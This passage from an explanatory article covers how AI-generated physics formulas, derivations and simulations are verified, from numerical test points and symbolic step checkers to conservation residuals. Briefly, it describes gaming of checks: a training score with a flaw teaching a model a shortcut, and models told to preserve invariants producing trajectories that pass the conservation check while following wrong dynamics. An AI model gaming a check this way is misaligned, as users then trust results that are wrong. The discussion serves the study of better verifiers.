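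They also passed the work to a stronger model by hand. The search had expressed each Legendre coefficient as the sum of an infinite tail of Gegenbauer coefficients $b_{2m}$. The researchers gave this result to a larger version of Deep Think and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. It pointed out that an infinite tail equals the total minus the terms before it, and that the total has an exact value:

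$$C_{2j}=(4j+1)\Big(C_0-\sum_{m=0}^{j-1}b_{2m}\Big),\qquad C_0=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cin}(2N\pi),$$

where Cin is a standard relative of the cosine integral. Each coefficient now needs only a finite sum, although the formula for $I$ is still an infinite series over $j$. The February account overstated the gain by listing the cost of this method as constant however large $N$ is. The March account lists it as growing in proportion to $N$, and reports that Method 4 was slightly faster in practice.

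The simple formula for large $N$ took more human involvement. The researchers asked Deep Think for one, tested its first answer against numerical values and found that it needed a further term. They asked for that term and got another infinite series. Further prompting led the model to a compact expression for the series, and the final result was

$$I(N,\alpha)\approx\frac{4\pi}{\sin^2\alpha}\left[\gamma+\ln(N\pi\sin\alpha)+\cos\alpha\,\ln\tan\frac{\alpha}{2}\right].$$

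The extra term matters. At $\alpha=30$ degrees and $N=1000$, the bracket is about 6.8 with it and 8.6 without it.

For a square loop, $\sin\alpha=1$ and $\cos\alpha=0$, so the formula becomes $4\pi[\gamma+\ln(N\pi)]$. Scherrer had derived this result for even $N$ and GPT-5 Pro for odd $N$, each by a different route. This agreement is good evidence for the new formula because it doesn't depend on the numerical integral that the search used for scoring.

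### A missing factor in Method 5

The stronger model also found a mistake in one of the six derivations. Method 5 calculates the Legendre coefficients one after another. It begins with the plain integrals

$$g_{2j}=\int_{-1}^{1}f_N(t)P_{2j}(t)\,dt,$$

which are related to the coefficients by $C_{2j}=\tfrac{4j+1}{2}\,g_{2j}$. Integration by parts gives

$$2j(2j-1)\,g_{2j}=R_j,$$

where $R_j$ stands for a Bessel function term plus a sum of the earlier $g$ values. Rewriting this in terms of $C_{2j}$ gives

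$$\frac{4j(2j-1)}{4j+1}\,C_{2j}=R_j.$$

The original derivation omitted the factor $4j+1$ from the denominator. At $j=1$ the correct equation is $\tfrac45 C_2=R_1$, so $C_2=\tfrac54R_1$. Without the factor, the equation becomes $4C_2=R_1$, so $C_2=\tfrac14R_1$, which is one fifth of the correct value.

For $N=1$, $R_1\approx-1.125$, which gives $C_2\approx-1.406$ with the factor and $-0.281$ without it. As an independent check, Method 6 has $C_0\approx1.219$ and $b_0=1.5$, so $C_2=5\times(1.219-1.5)\approx-1.406$, which agrees with the corrected equation.

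The coefficient enters the integral as a square, so its contribution would be 25 times too small. For a square loop, this one mistake would raise $I(1,\alpha)$ from about 16.2 to about 18.6, an error of 15%. The same mistake would also affect the later coefficients.

A numerical check should easily catch a 15% error, so it's puzzling that the mistake survived until a stronger model read the derivation. The researchers do not say whether the tested Python code contained the same error, but the most likely explanation is that it did not. A program could calculate the values of $g_{2j}$ first, using an equation that has no factor of $4j+1$, and then convert them to coefficients. Its numbers would be right even though the accompanying LaTeX was wrong. This is an inference, and there are other possibilities. For example, the mistake may have entered when a person or a model wrote up the method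 after the search.

Method 5 was accurate in the comparison at $N=20$, but that result is inconclusive because the researchers may have run it after correcting the equation.

If this inference is right, the weakness is that nothing in the score ensures that a candidate's Python and LaTeX describe the same calculation. The verifier runs the Python, while a physicist reads and reuses the LaTeX. One partial remedy is to have separate software translate the LaTeX into code and test that code instead. In this case a language model found the mistake by reading, but comparing two methods for the same coefficients also exposes it, which is one reason to collect six methods even though one would have answered the question.

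### Simpler and related designs

Tree search is one of several ways to combine a proposer with a verifier. The simplest alternative is to have the model write several complete answers independently and keep the one that scores best. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of five will be right about 83% of the time, and this method will select a right answer in those cases if the verifier scores right answers above wrong ones.

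*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) describes an agent for which this approach works well. The agent, built on GPT-5, investigates a simulated physical system without knowing its laws. For a mechanical system, it starts out knowing little more than the number of coordinates or particles. It chooses starting conditions, observes the motion, analyses the data with code it writes, and finally submits a program that should reproduce the motion. The researchers made five attempts on each mechanical system, and in all but three of the systems, at least one attempt found the correct model.

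A scientist wouldn't know the correct model in advance, but could run new experiments and keep whichever program predicts them best. The agent was less dependable at judging its own attempts. It reliably picked an exactly correct model when it had produced one, but otherwise it often chose a model with the right general behaviour, such as having both trapped and escaping trajectories, over the closest numerical fit. That isn't always a bad preference, since a model with the right structure may be easier to repair.

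Filtering is easy to run in parallel, but no attempt builds on the results of another. Aygün and colleagues compared it with their tree search on two tasks, combining genetic data from different laboratories and forecasting flu, using five language models. The tree search did better in every comparison except GPT-5 on the genetic data. In flu forecasting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error score was 92.4 with filtering and 72.7 with the tree search. In three of the ten comparisons, including the GPT-5 exception, the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the advantage depends on the model and the task. A search adds little when a model is likely to succeed at the first attempt.

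A second design repairs an answer after the verifier rejects it, as Vyas and Stoev's filter designer does. The cosmic-string search also did some repair when it returned error messages. A pure repair loop repeatedly revises one answer, while a tree search keeps its earlier candidates and can go back to them.

Repair can waste effort if the basic idea is wrong, because the model keeps patching a solution that cannot work. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes how Google's mathematics agent, Aletheia, addresses this problem. Aletheia sends a solution with minor faults to a reviser, but if the solution has a critical flaw, it writes a new one from the beginning. It can also report that it has failed, which saved its users time. Its verifier is a language model rather than a numerical check.

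Numerical feedback is usually less informative for this kind of sorting. A 15% error could come from one missing factor or from a completely mistaken approach. To be useful, a repair loop therefore needs more than one number from the verifier, such as the error at several values of $N$ and $\alpha$. An error that disappears at particular angles might point to one faulty term in the series.

The third design uses the verifier's scores to train the model. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training can carry an improvement over to new problems, whereas a search leaves the model unchanged and has to start again on each one. The Deep Think model that Woodruff and colleagues applied to research problems had already been trained in this general way on mathematical reasoning and theorem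 proving. Training is worthwhile when there are many similar problems to learn from, but a search makes more sense for a single integral.

A flaw in the score also does more harm in training than in a search. In the cosmic-string search, a candidate that merely integrated numerically would have been one bad entry among 600, and a researcher reading the best results could have thrown it out. If a training process rewarded the same shortcut thousands of times, the model would learn to use it, including on problems where nobody reads the code.

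## What does numerical agreement prove about a formula?

When a formula matches a numerical calculation at every point a verifier tries, the agreement can be strong evidence that the formula also holds at values nobody tested. In some cases one can calculate how strong that evidence is. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the derivation is sound, because invalid reasoning can end in a true formula.

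### How many test points are enough?

Suppose a formula is wrong on a fraction $f$ of the values it should cover, and the verifier picks $n$ test points at random. Each point misses the wrong region with probability $1-f$, so the chance that they all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n .$$

If a formula is wrong on 10% of its domain, 30 random test points will miss the error about 4% of the time. If it is wrong on 1%, 100 points will miss it about 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss below 5% takes roughly $3/f$ points, where $f$ is the fraction of the domain on which the formula is wrong. That is 30 points in the first case and 300 in the second.

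$f$ is the share of the domain where a wrong formula's error exceeds the verifier's tolerance. Two different formulas made of standard smooth functions usually agree exactly only at isolated points, so with perfect arithmetic and no tolerance, almost any test point would be enough to detect the wrong one. With a tolerance, a wrong formula that is a good approximation can have a very small $f$.

The large-$N$ formula for square cosmic-string loops, $4\pi[\gamma+\ln(N\pi)]$, is a good approximation of this kind, visibly off only below about $N=5$. Suppose the verifier draws $N$ at random from 1 to 100, and its tolerance is loose enough to pass the formula from $N=5$ upward. The formula would then fail at only four values, and 30 tests would miss all four 29% of the time. A person who knows that approximations tend to fail at the ends of a range would test $N=1$.

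The calculation also assumes that the points are random. Tests at regularly spaced points can all miss the same error. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number, so a verifier that tests only whole numbers can't distinguish it from zero. Similarly, software that tests an engineering condition only on a grid can miss violations between the grid points.

Random test points are sometimes unsuitable because many of them make no physical sense. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a system where leading language models choose test inputs that cover the physically meaningful range. This is sensible, but the formula $(1-f)^n$ no longer applies, and the model that chooses the tests may miss the same special case as the model that wrote the answer.

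### Testing hundreds of candidates

A search makes false acceptance more likely because it gives the verifier many wrong candidates to pass. In the cosmic-string search there were about 480 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier passes each wrong candidate with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 480 passes is

$$1-0.99^{480}\approx 0.99 ,$$

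and on average almost five will pass.

Real candidates are not independent, because the model writes many of them by revising earlier ones and repeats their mistakes. If all 480 contained the same mistake and were tested at the same points, they would pass or fail together, and the chance of a false acceptance would be back to 1%. In an actual search, the chance is somewhere between 1% and the figure for independent candidates.

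Adding test points reduces the risk quickly. If a formula is wrong on 10% of the domain, 44 random points reduce the chance of falsely accepting it to 1%. With 480 such candidates, about 103 points reduce the chance of falsely accepting any of them to 1%. But the wrong formulas that survive a first round of tests tend to have a small $f$, so a second round of random points will catch a smaller share of them than the first round did.

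### When a few points amount to a proof

For polynomials, there is a much stronger guarantee called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let $P$ be a polynomial that is not identically zero, with total degree $d$ (the largest sum of exponents in any term, so $x^2y^3$ has degree 5). Choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a finite set $S$. Then

$$\Pr[P=0]\le \frac{d}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of values in the set.

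To compare two polynomial formulas, one applies the lemma to their difference. If the difference has degree at most 20 and the verifier picks random whole numbers from one to a million for the variables, two different formulas agree with probability at most 0.002%. The probability that they agree at two random points is less than one in a billion. These bounds don't depend on the number of variables.

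Agreement at a few points can prove that two polynomials in one variable are identical. A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, so two polynomials of degree $d$ that agree at $d+1$ points are the same polynomial. For example, checking that $(x+1)^2$ equals $x^2+2x+1$ at three different values of $x$ proves that they are equal for every $x$.

This works because a limit on the degree is known beforehand. Without such a limit, the same number of agreements proves nothing. Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, recall a well-known misleading pattern. Suppose $n$ points on a circle are joined in every possible pair by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at one place inside the circle. For one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests the formula $2^{n-1}$. For six points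 the count is 31 rather than 32. The correct formula is a polynomial of degree 4, but $2^{n-1}$ is not a polynomial, so its five agreements do not guarantee that it is correct.

The lemma does not apply to most formulas in physics. They contain logarithms, square roots or Bessel functions, which have no degree. Computers also usually evaluate them in rounded arithmetic, where a result of exactly zero is only weak evidence that the true value is zero. The lemma does apply to ratios of polynomials, because cross-multiplying turns a claim about them into a claim about polynomials.

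### A pattern that holds seven times

A famous set of integrals, named after the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein, shows how misleading close agreement can be. Write $\operatorname{sinc}x$ for $\sin x/x$. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \operatorname{sinc}x\,dx=\frac{\pi}{2},\qquad \int_0^\infty \operatorname{sinc}x\,\operatorname{sinc}\frac{x}{3}\,dx=\frac{\pi}{2},$$

and the answer stays exactly $\pi/2$ as one multiplies in $\operatorname{sinc}(x/5)$, $\operatorname{sinc}(x/7)$ and so on, up to $\operatorname{sinc}(x/13)$. That makes seven integrals. The eighth, which includes $\operatorname{sinc}(x/15)$, is smaller than $\pi/2$. From the exact value in *Integration by differentiation* (2016), the gap is about $2.3\times10^{-11}$:

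$$\frac{\pi}{2}=1.57079632679\ldots,\qquad \text{eighth integral}=1.57079632677\ldots$$

A verifier that checked only ten decimal places would accept the formula "always $\pi/2$" for the eighth integral too. People can make the same mistake even when their software shows the difference. According to Majumdar and Trizac, the difference first appeared in a numerical calculation and was attributed to a software bug.

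Their paper explains intuitively why the pattern breaks, using a crowd of walkers on a line who all start at zero. Each takes a first step of random length, anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, which spreads the crowd evenly over that interval. The next steps have maximum lengths of $1/3$, $1/5$, $1/7$ and so on. Each integral equals $\pi$ times the density of walkers at zero, which is $1/2$ after the first step.

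Later steps move the walkers around, but the crowd is evenly spread near zero, so as many arrive there as leave. The density at zero can change only if the later steps add up to more than 1, so that the effect of the crowd's edge, at distance 1, reaches the middle. The sum $1/3+1/5+\dots+1/13$ is about 0.955, which is too small. Adding $1/15$ brings it to about 1.022, and the density at zero falls.

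The same picture explains why the fall is so small. To cross a distance of 1, a walker has to take seven steps in the same direction, each almost as long as possible. The probability of that, counting both directions, is about one in 68 billion, and it exactly equals the fraction by which the eighth integral falls short.

Mathematicians have found much more extreme cases. *a curious integral* (2023) discusses an integral of an infinite product of cosines that agrees with $\pi/8$ to 41 decimal places but is not equal to it. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (Baillie, 2011) describes an identity between a sum and an integral of sinc products that holds for every $N$ from 0 to 40,248. At $N = 40{,}249$, the two sides differ by about $8\times10^{-226577}$. No realistic numerical test would find that error, but a theorem gives the exact cutoff: the identity holds only while $1+1/3+1/5+\dots+1/(2N+1)$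 is less than $2\pi$.

These examples are unusual, and people collected them because they are surprising. A language model's wrong formula normally has a missing factor or a wrong sign, and its error is far larger than $10^{-11}$. A wrong formula is more likely to pass a numerical check when it is a good approximation, or when a search has tuned it until its error is small.

### What better tests add

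Higher precision helps separate a true identity from a near miss and shows whether a small discrepancy is real. *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) demonstrates how to check a result by calculating it at 60 and then 70 decimal places and comparing the two values. In one case, ordinary machine precision gave only the first three digits correctly. In another, it got every digit and the exponent wrong.

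Precision matters even more when someone starts with a number and looks for a formula that fits it. *Experimental Mathematics and Mathematical Physics* (2010) describes the standard technique. A researcher computes an integral to very high precision, lists constants that might appear in the answer, and uses an algorithm called PSLQ to find whole-number multiples of them that fit.

The risk of a coincidental match is easy to estimate when the set of candidate formulas is known. Suppose the candidates have the form $p+q\pi+r\ln 2$, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are whole numbers between $-1000$ and $1000$. There are about eight billion such combinations, and some of them will fall within about a millionth of any moderate number. A match to six digits is therefore no evidence for the formula, but a match to 30 digits would be hard to explain as a coincidence. When a language model guesses a closed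 form from a few decimal places, the match may also be a coincidence, but the risk is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many candidate forms the guess was drawn from.

Agreement to high precision at the same few points doesn't show whether a formula holds elsewhere. Testing that requires held-out parameters, which are values the verifier withholds until the search is over. A search selects the candidates that do best on the scored points, so a good score at those points is partly a result of the selection.

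*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) shows why fresh cases matter. Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, to look for a measure of how complicated a singular point on a geometric shape is. The measure had to fall, sometimes after a delay, as a standard procedure smoothed the point out. AlphaEvolve found one with no violations on 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a general conjecture about it.

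Bérczi extended the set to 100 harder cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new measure that passed them all. The second perfect score is better evidence than the first because the cases were harder. But the search again used every case for scoring, so none was held out, and Bérczi presents the general statements as conjectures.

Limiting cases test a formula where its answer is known for other reasons. A wrong solution printed by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, shows how effective they can be. The problem concerns a simulation of dark-matter haloes, the clumps in which galaxies form. The simulated density is

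$$n=\bar n\,\max(0,\,1+b\,\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a random fluctuation with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $b$ says how strongly haloes respond to it. The maximum prevents the density from becoming negative. The question asks for the effective response once this clipping is taken into account.

The solution needed the average of $\delta$ over the part of the bell curve that isn't clipped. It gave

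$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-1/(2b^2\sigma^2)},$$

but the correct expression has $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$. A second integral also had one power of $\sigma$ too many. At $\sigma=1$ both mistakes disappear, so a verifier that tested these integrals only at that convenient value would pass them for every $b$.

Taking the limit of small $\sigma$ exposes the error without numerical integration. When the fluctuations are tiny, the density almost never gets near zero, so clipping has no effect and the effective response must be $b$. The wrong solution gives approximately $b\sigma$, which goes to zero. Many wrong formulas have the right limit, so a limiting case can't confirm a formula, but it can reject one for a reason that a physicist understands.

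### A right answer from a wrong step

Cancelling the sixes in

$$\frac{16}{64}=\frac{1}{4}$$

gives the right value by an invalid step. As with the averaging argument for the integral of $\sin^2 x$, no test of the final answer can reveal the mistake. Checking each line separately doesn't automatically help either, because the fraction before the step and the fraction after it really are equal.

To expose the mistake, one has to test the rule instead of the result. Cancelling the threes in $13/34$ also gives $1/4$, but $13/34$ is about 0.38. In general form, the rule claims that

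$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c}=\frac{a}{c},$$

and almost any choice of digits disproves it. So a numerical or symbolic check can catch an invalid step if someone states the step generally enough.

Physics derivations often contain free parameters such as masses and angles, which makes them easier to check numerically than calculations with fixed numbers. If a step drops a factor, the expressions before and after it will differ at most parameter values. The check doesn't help when the model writes down a final formula from memory without deriving it, or when the written derivation differs from the code the verifier runs, as probably happened with Method 5 in the cosmic-string search.

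### Checking every step with algebra software

Gao and colleagues built a verifier that checks the steps of a derivation. They used SymPy, a free Python library for symbolic mathematics, for the algebra. They tested the verifier on TPBench, a set of 57 problems in particle theory and cosmology, from undergraduate to research level.

For each problem, a language model wrote 50 solutions, each ending in a Python function that computed the final formula. The system ran these functions on five test inputs and grouped the solutions that gave identical outputs. It kept one solution from each group to avoid repeating the computationally intensive part of the process.

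The same language model then graded the remaining solutions. It divided each one into steps, about eight on average, wrote a SymPy script to redo the calculation in each step, and compared the output with the solution's result. It then marked the whole solution right or wrong. The model repeated this ten times for each solution, and the system chose the solution with the highest average mark. If several solutions were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs.

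The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, were as follows.

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average) | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Four extra rounds of reasoning | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Model judges solutions without algebra software | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer among 50 | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step symbolic verifier | 71.4% | 54.5% |
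| At least one of 50 correct | 85.7% | 63.6% |

The last row is a ceiling, since no method can choose a correct solution if the model never wrote one.

On the research-level problems in Level 5, the verifier came close to this ceiling, but there were only 11 problems. It chose the correct answer on six of them, and the most common answer was correct on four. On Level 4 the verifier did worse than the most common answer, with ten correct to eleven. Across all three models that Gao and colleagues tested, the verifier chose correctly in 48 of 86 cases and the most common answer was correct in 42, with a ceiling of 60. This suggests a real but modest advantage, although the 86 cases are not independent because the three models faced many of the same problems.

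It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the algebra software. The simpler judge only had to label a solution correct or incorrect, while the symbolic verifier also had to go through it step by step. A fairer comparison would include a judge that reads every step without running any code.

SymPy did catch the extra powers of $\sigma$ in the halo problem. It redid both integrals and got expressions that differed from the solution's. It also confirmed that the later algebra was consistent with the solution's wrong integrals, so the researchers knew where the mistake began.

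The software can't formalise everything that physicists write. It handled ordinary algebra, calculus and residues (a tool for integrals in the complex plane), but it could only partly check limits and approximations. It could not handle general tensor calculations in curved spacetime or advanced path integrals. The grader sometimes marked correct steps of this kind as unverifiable and penalised the solution, which is a false rejection.

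A more serious weakness is that the language model selects what to check. In a problem about particles created by an expanding universe, one step concerned a complex-valued time at which the particle's frequency becomes zero. One of the model's scripts contained no working calculation for this step, only reasoning in the comments. The grader confirmed the step.

The algebra in the step was correct, but the step seems to have used the wrong physics. In this problem, the universe expands according to one rule before time zero and another afterwards. The solution used the earlier rule to find its special time, although the real part of that time is after zero. The grader rejected the solution for a different reason, a missing factor later on. If the solution had included that factor, checking the algebra alone would have missed the larger mistake.

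These scores are from 2025 models and are weak evidence of current error rates. The verifier's design is still relevant because stronger models don't help SymPy handle path integrals or decide whether a formula applies.

### Later work on derivations

Some later systems give more of the work to separate language models. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes one for theoretical physics that keeps a record of each assumption, derivation and result. A reviewing model receives only one entry from this record and the entries it depends on. It can run its own calculations, and it returns a verdict with reasons and, if it finds one, a counterexample. A second review checks the entire solution for missing steps and for results that the solver had replaced but still relied on.

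A reviewer that doesn't see the solver's other reasoning should be less likely to repeat the solver's mistake. However, the solver chooses which steps are important enough for individual review. If it wrongly labels a step routine, only the review of the whole solution can catch an error in that step.

Formal proof is the most demanding alternative to numerical checking. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that physicists should write definitions and results in languages that a proof checker can read, partly because AI systems now produce derivations so quickly. A formal proof covers every value allowed by the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't depend on sampling or numerical precision. Later proofs can reuse the same definitions.

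A proof checker can accept a proof without having checked the original derivation. *FormalScience* (2026) reports on physics statements and proofs translated into Lean. In one example, the translation replaced a quantum state vector with a single complex number. In another, it skipped all the vector calculus in a problem about electric charge. Lean correctly checked the translated proofs, but they left out much of the physics.

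In about a third of the examples, the Lean proof used a different strategy from the original. Such a proof establishes that the result is true, but the original argument may still contain a mistake.

### A relation that waited twelve years for a proof

A result about jammed spheres shows what a derivation can add to a numerical match that physicists already believed. Spheres packed more and more tightly eventually lock together and become rigid. Near this point, quantities such as the sizes of gaps between spheres follow power laws, with exponents that are almost the same in two, three or more dimensions.

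Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2013), in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension. III*, calculated these exponents in a theory with infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is simpler. The theory has three basic exponents:

$$a=0.29213\ldots,\qquad b=0.70787\ldots,\qquad c=0.41574\ldots$$

The researchers could prove that $b=(1+c)/2$. They also saw that $a+b=1$ to the precision of their calculation, but they couldn't prove it.

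There were good reasons to believe the relation anyway. It is simple enough to find without searching through billions of combinations. It also led to the same formulas connecting the physical exponents that Matthieu Wyart and others had separately derived by assuming that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable. This independent support was probably stronger evidence than a few more digits of agreement would have been.

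In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026), Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, two of the original researchers, report that they finally obtained a proof with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which derived it essentially by itself in a conversation of 40 prompts. They first had the model study the equations numerically and write a C++ program to test the relation at high precision, and they asked for a proof only at the end. This order makes sense because a failed numerical test would have kept them from trying to prove something false.

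The numerical program couldn't check the proof, so the two physicists checked it themselves. They found inconsistencies in an early version, and the model corrected them. They also removed some passages they considered obscure and unnecessary.

The central idea is short. The theory contains a function $p(t)$, which comes from a probability, and another function $u(t)$, which goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. Multiplying the equation for $p$ by $u(1-u)$ and integrating gives, after many terms cancel,

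$$c\,(D-2N)=(1-a-b)\,K,$$

where

$$K=\int p\,u(1-u)\,dt,\quad N=\int p\,u^2(1-u)\,dt,\quad D=\int p\,(u')^2\,dt .$$

The original theory had already established that $D=2N$, which means the system is on the edge of instability. The left side is therefore zero, so $(1-a-b)K=0$. If $K$ isn't zero, $a+b$ must equal 1.

Proving that $K$ isn't zero was difficult. Numerically, $u$ stays between 0 and 1, which makes $K$ positive. This is enough for practical purposes but is not a proof, because the equation for $u$ has other solutions that become negative in places, and a proof has to show that the physical solution is not one of them. The paper does this by tracing $u$ back to an earlier stage of the theory, where it is only ever 0 or 1, and showing that the equation governing its evolution keeps it between 0 and 1.

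In their proof, Parisi and Zamponi assume several parts of the original theory, including that the solution it describes exists and that the approximation used near jamming is valid. Numerical work supports these assumptions, but nobody has proved them with full rigour. The result is a derivation within the theory, and it leaves open how well packings in infinitely many dimensions represent real ones.

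The derivation also allows sharper numerical tests. The relation $a+b=1$ concerns a single set of numbers, so a verifier can only check it to more digits. The equation with $D$, $N$ and $K$ holds for any $c$ between 0 and 1, with the corresponding values of $a$ and $b$. A verifier could test it at many values of $c$ where $D$ and $2N$ differ, which would almost certainly reveal a mistake in the cancellations.

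The proof uses little beyond integration by parts and careful algebra, so its authors wondered why they had missed it. They had expected a deep, hidden connection between the two functions in the theory and had never tried the simpler approach.

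## How can a simulation be checked when the answer is unknown?

Engineers usually run a simulation because nobody knows the answer, so a verifier often has no reference value to compare the output with. The verifier can still test whether the output satisfies the governing equations, whether quantities such as energy stay constant when they should, and whether the result converges as the grid gets finer. Each test misses errors that another would catch.

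### Code that runs but solves the wrong equations

A solver reports only whether it solved the equations it was given. If the input for a heated plate leaves out the heater, the software will calculate the temperature of an unheated plate, and the resulting map will look smooth and believable.

In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation framework. A MOOSE input file is a list of building blocks, and each block adds a known term to the equations. Software can therefore read the file, reconstruct the equations and compare them with the intended ones without running the simulation. The researchers did this for 220 tasks, using reference files written by experts. They counted a file as faithful if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on a weighted comparison of equation terms,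 boundary conditions, starting conditions, coefficients and time scheme.

When the three main models could repair their files using only the software's error messages, 39% to 40% of the tasks ended with a file that ran but encoded the wrong physics. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 83% of the files ran, but only 43% both ran and encoded the right physics. Telling the model which equation terms were wrong raised that share to 60%, though 31% of the files still ran with the wrong physics. The files counted as running include those that began solving without an error but might have failed later.

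Outside a benchmark, no expert has written down the intended equations, so the system uses a language model to extract them from the user's description. If the model misreads the description, the file and the reference can contain the same wrong equations. The comparison also can't show whether the grid is fine enough or the solver converged, so a verifier has to examine the output to check those.

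### Residuals and conserved quantities

The most direct test of a simulation's output is to compute its residual. Many systems obey an equation of the form $\dot{x}=F(x)$, where $x$ is the state and $\dot{x}$ its rate of change. The residual of a trajectory is $\dot{x}-F(x)$, and *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) treats a non-zero residual as a sign that the system could not produce that trajectory.

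Take a mass on a spring, which in suitable units obeys $x''=-x$. Writing $v$ for its velocity gives two equations, $x'=v$ and $v'=-x$. If someone releases the mass from $x=1$, its exact motion is $x=\cos t$, $v=-\sin t$, which repeats every $2\pi$. Suppose a model submits

$$x=\cos(1.01t),\qquad v=-\sin(1.01t).$$

Substituting these into the two equations leaves the residuals

$$x'-v=-0.01\sin(1.01t),\qquad v'+x=-0.01\cos(1.01t),$$

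which have a combined size of 0.01 at every moment. That is small, but the submitted motion gains 1% of a cycle on every cycle. At $t=100\pi$ the true mass has completed 50 cycles and is back at $x=1$. The submitted one has completed 50.5 and is at $x=-1$, as far away as it can be.

A conservation check, which tests whether a quantity that should stay constant does so, would miss this. Here that quantity is the energy, $(x^2+v^2)/2$. Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the submitted trajectory has an energy of exactly 1/2 at all times. A mass that never moves would also pass the check, because its energy is constant too.

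| Trajectory | Energy | Size of residual | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=\cos t,\ v=-\sin t$ | Constant | 0 | Nothing |
| $x=\cos(1.01t),\ v=-\sin(1.01t)$ | Constant | 0.01 | Half a cycle out at $t=100\pi$ |
| $x=1,\ v=0$ forever | Constant | 1 | The mass should move |
| $x=0,\ v=0$ forever | Constant | 0 | The mass should start at $x=1$ |

The last row passes both tests because a mass at rest in the middle stays there. A verifier therefore has to check the starting conditions as well as the equation.

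Conservation checks are still useful because many numerical errors change the energy. The simplest way to simulate the spring is Euler's method, which repeatedly advances the state by a short time step using its current rate of change. With steps of 0.1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01, so after 100 steps the energy is 2.7 times its correct value. The check reveals this error without a reference trajectory.

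Conserved quantities can be less familiar than energy. *MPINeuralODE* (2026) applies the same idea to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe populations of prey $x$ and predators $y$:

$$x'=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad y'=\delta xy-\gamma y.$$

The populations rise and fall in a closed loop, and along each loop the quantity

$$H=\delta x-\gamma\ln x+\beta y-\alpha\ln y$$

stays constant. Any drift in $H$ beyond the solver's own numerical error shows that the simulated populations have left their loop.

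A conservation check must use a quantity that the problem actually conserves. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tested several checks on a neural network that simulates bouncing balls. It scored each check by the probability of ranking an inaccurate trajectory as worse than an accurate one, so guessing scores 0.5. Energy drift scored between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on how far ahead the network predicted. Momentum drift did no better than guessing in most cases, because a ball's momentum reverses when it hits a wall, so the drift mostly reflected the number of collisions. Comparing one long step with two steps of half the length was competitive with the energy check throughout, and it doesn't require choosing a conserved quantity.

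### Measuring a residual from a table of numbers

A simulation normally returns a table of states at separate times, so the verifier has to estimate the rates of change. The obvious method subtracts the previous value from the next one and divides by the time between them. If the spring's table has an entry every 0.5 time units, this method gives an apparent residual of 0.041 for the correct trajectory and 0.032 for the wrong one, so the verifier would rank the wrong one higher.

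A safer method is to use a trusted solver to advance each state in the table to the next time, then compare the result with the next state in the table. The correct trajectory then has no mismatch beyond the solver's own small error, and the wrong one has a mismatch of 0.005 at every step.

In *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, Rushdi studied both types of check on numerical solutions that six frontier language models produced for dynamical systems. Rushdi found three kinds of failure. In catastrophic divergence, the numbers move far from the true solution. In trivial-invariant collapse, the trajectory keeps a conserved quantity constant in a trivial way, as the motionless mass does. The third kind, phase drift, is the fault in the $\cos(1.01t)$ trajectory.

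Rushdi's conservation residual, $R$, measures the drift in a conserved quantity. It detects catastrophic divergence but not phase drift, and a collapsed trajectory satisfies it trivially. The second measure, step consistency $S$, tests whether the trajectory satisfies the equation locally, which detects both phase drift and collapsed trajectories.

Ranking a model's solutions by $S$ gave a similar order to ranking them by their true error. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across the six models. When Rushdi left out one task at a time, the correlation stayed between 0.81 and 0.90.

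These results are good, but they don't give a false acceptance rate. A rank correlation shows which of a model's solutions are worse, but not where to set the threshold for accepting them. The right threshold also depends on the length of the simulation. A residual of 0.01 does little harm over one swing of the spring but ruins the answer over 50.

Some models made almost the same error each time, while others' errors varied by a factor of more than 1,000 across identical prompts. One accurate solution from a model in the second group is poor evidence that its next will be accurate, so a verifier has to check every output.

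Rushdi also found that prompting models to preserve the invariants can make the conservation check useless, because some models then produced trajectories that preserved them but followed the wrong dynamics. $S$ is better at catching these errors because a wrong trajectory has to violate the equation somewhere.

For a small system, calculating $S$ at every step takes about as much work as solving the problem directly, so an engineer could run the trusted solver instead of using the language model. The check is more useful for measuring how reliable models are, or for large simulations where the verifier can test a sample of the steps.

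### Refining the grid

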